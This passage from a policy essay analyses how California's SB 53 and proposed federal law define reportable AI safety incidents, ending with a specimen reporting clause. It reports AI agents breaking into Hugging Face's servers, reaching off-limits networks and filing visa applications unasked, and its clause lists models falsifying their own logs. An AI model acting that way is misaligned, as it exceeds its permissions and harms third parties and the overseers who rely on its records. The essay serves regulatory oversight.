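Lobbying affects both routes. California's legislature added the injury conditions late, among other changes made in response to opponents. Agencies usually have to publish a proposal and consider comments, which leaves a record of who asked for what. But the companies with the largest legal departments tend to write the most comments, and only a few companies train frontier models. A reasonable compromise is to let the regulator make changes to the list that lapse after a set period unless the legislature adopts them. The regulator could then respond to a new kind of incident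 within months, and elected politicians would still have to vote to keep the change.

### California's response to the missed incident

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI limited these incidents to behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

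OpenAI's wording requires no injury or minimum damage, and "could" extends it to some near misses. It would fairly clearly have covered the Hugging Face break-in. But it joins two conditions with "and", so it might not cover a model vandalising a public website without being able to reach anything confidential. It would not cover the visa applications either, since the model apparently used a form open to anyone. The definition fits the incident that prompted it much better than those that came to light before and after.

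The legislative session was nearly over by then. On 18 September, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, including extending the definition of a critical safety incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that large developers had recently reported. The order doesn't define "loss of control", which also caused trouble under SB 53. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that the recommendations could lead to a special legislative session.

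GovAI published its brief on the same day as the order, and its proposals are more specific in some respects. The brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also specify which data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of cases that are serious enough, and make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Better tracing matters for the threshold because a victim can report a break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, as Hugging Face did.

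California released the recommendations on 18 November. The summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says they would "expand safety incident reporting" but gives no threshold or deadline. Most of the announcement is about other powers, such as ordering an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The governor presented the recommendations as a blueprint for state legislation, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026), so companies have no new duty yet.

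The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions only from supporters. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, found the part on incident reporting very close to what he would have recommended, but added that a lot depends on the wording of the eventual bill. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, welcomed a proposal to treat companies that invest heavily in AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue. That could expose companies with little revenue to SB 53's penalties, which currently apply only above $500 million. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly from January to put "full incident reporting" into law.

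Even with a new definition of an incident, the law wouldn't cover models that don't count as frontier models, such as one involved in Anthropic's cases, so the legislature may also need to change which models the law covers.

Some objections to OpenAI's request concern cost. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, says that new monitoring duties could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI itself had argued a year earlier that early-stage companies couldn't absorb the compliance costs that large ones could. It now says that strengthening security for its own training and testing has required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

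The objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. Filing a short notice takes little effort, while monitoring every training run takes staff and computing power. A very small start-up would probably be exempt from both duties, because it wouldn't train a model with more than 10^26 operations. But the two duties are hard to separate, because a wider duty to report produces few extra reports if developers don't look for incidents. Kimura himself accepted that the changes could both favour OpenAI and be necessary for safety.

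### One federal rule

Others oppose any change to California's law and would prefer a single national duty. A frontier developer usually offers the same model across the country, and a break-in by an AI agent has no obvious connection to one state. If California dropped its injury condition and New York and Illinois kept theirs, a developer would have to apply two definitions to the same event. The burden may be modest, since a company can use the strictest definition everywhere, but the regulators would still receive different sets of reports.

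SB 53 already has a way to avoid duplicate duties. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal text must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require a report to California. A developer that tells the office it intends to comply by following the federal text fulfills SB 53's reporting duty as long as it meets the federal standards. Failing to meet them violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions.

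The test of equivalence is itself a flexible standard. A federal duty might have a shorter deadline but a narrower threshold, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Accepting guidance documents makes the route more useful. If a developer chose to follow a designated federal guideline that was otherwise voluntary, California could enforce it.

Such a guideline may be coming. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process. "Immediately" and "incidents" are both flexible standards, so California would need to see what the process adds before it could call the federal duty equivalent to its own.

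The FRONTIER bill would go much further than SB 53's voluntary route. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If "new" refers only to later laws, California would keep its present threshold but could not fix it. If the clause also displaces existing laws, the federal definition, which is wider on this point, would replace California's. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive reports and enforce the duty.

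Supporters of state action reply that Congress hasn't passed anything and may not do so soon. OpenAI takes a middle position. It wants states to adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". That would give California a reason to copy wording from the federal bill now, since the bill already has a loss-of-control provision that doesn't require an injury.

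A federal rule would be easier to accept if it could be amended without an act of Congress. Under the present bill, a mistake in the definition of an incident would apply nationwide until Congress corrected it, and no state could try a different definition in the meantime.

### A specimen clause

The following clause combines several of these designs. Bold type marks rules and italics mark standards. The numbers are illustrative, though most have precedents in existing laws or the EU's Code of Practice.

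> 1. A frontier developer must report each of these events to the regulator, whether it happens in training, testing, internal use or public use:
>
>    (a) a person dies or enters hospital, and there is specific evidence that a model contributed;
>
>    (b) a model enters another organisation's computer system without that organisation's permission;
>
>    (c) a model connects to a network that the developer had recorded as off limits;
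>
>    (d) anyone copies a frontier model's weights without permission recorded beforehand;
>
>    (e) a model deletes or falsifies a log of its own activity, except in a test recorded beforehand as a test of that behaviour.
>
> 2. The developer must also report any other event that a careful developer would regard as a sign of serious danger to the public, even if nobody has suffered harm and the event is unlike those in paragraph 1.
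>
> 3. The first notice is due within 72 hours after any of the developer's safety, security, legal or on-call staff learn facts that give reasonable grounds to suspect such an event. It is due within 24 hours if the event poses an imminent danger to life.
>
> 4. The notice must give the date of the event, the date on which staff learned of it, the model, any outside systems affected and whether the event is continuing. A report on the causes is due within 60 days of the notice. The developer must keep all related logs for five years.
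>
> 5. A developer that considers an event under paragraph 2 and decides not to report it must send the regulator a record of the event and its reasons within 30 days. It pays no penalty for a wrong decision made in good faith.
>
> 6. The regulator may add events to paragraph 1 or remove them after 45 days of public comment. A change lapses after two years unless the legislature adopts it.

The bold words still leave some room for argument. "Permission" in paragraph 1(b) works as a rule when a model breaks into a private server, but it is less clear whether a model has permission when a website is open to everyone. Paragraph 1(a) could also cause problems for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because some of them will die or enter hospital every day for unrelated reasons. The requirement of specific evidence is a standard meant to exclude those cases.

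Paragraph 1(c) could have led to a warning before the Hugging Face break-in, though it is unclear whether anybody would have acted on it. If the on-call staff who handled OpenAI's alert of 27 June had enough information to suspect that the agents had reached an off-limits network, the notice would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

The visa applications used a public form, so paragraph 1(b) might not apply to them, and the developer would have to decide under paragraph 2 whether a model filing official documents on its own is a sign of serious danger. If the developer decided it was not, the regulator would still receive a record within 30 days. The regulator could then propose adding a more clearly defined event to the list, such as a model submitting a form to a real organisation during a test without being asked.
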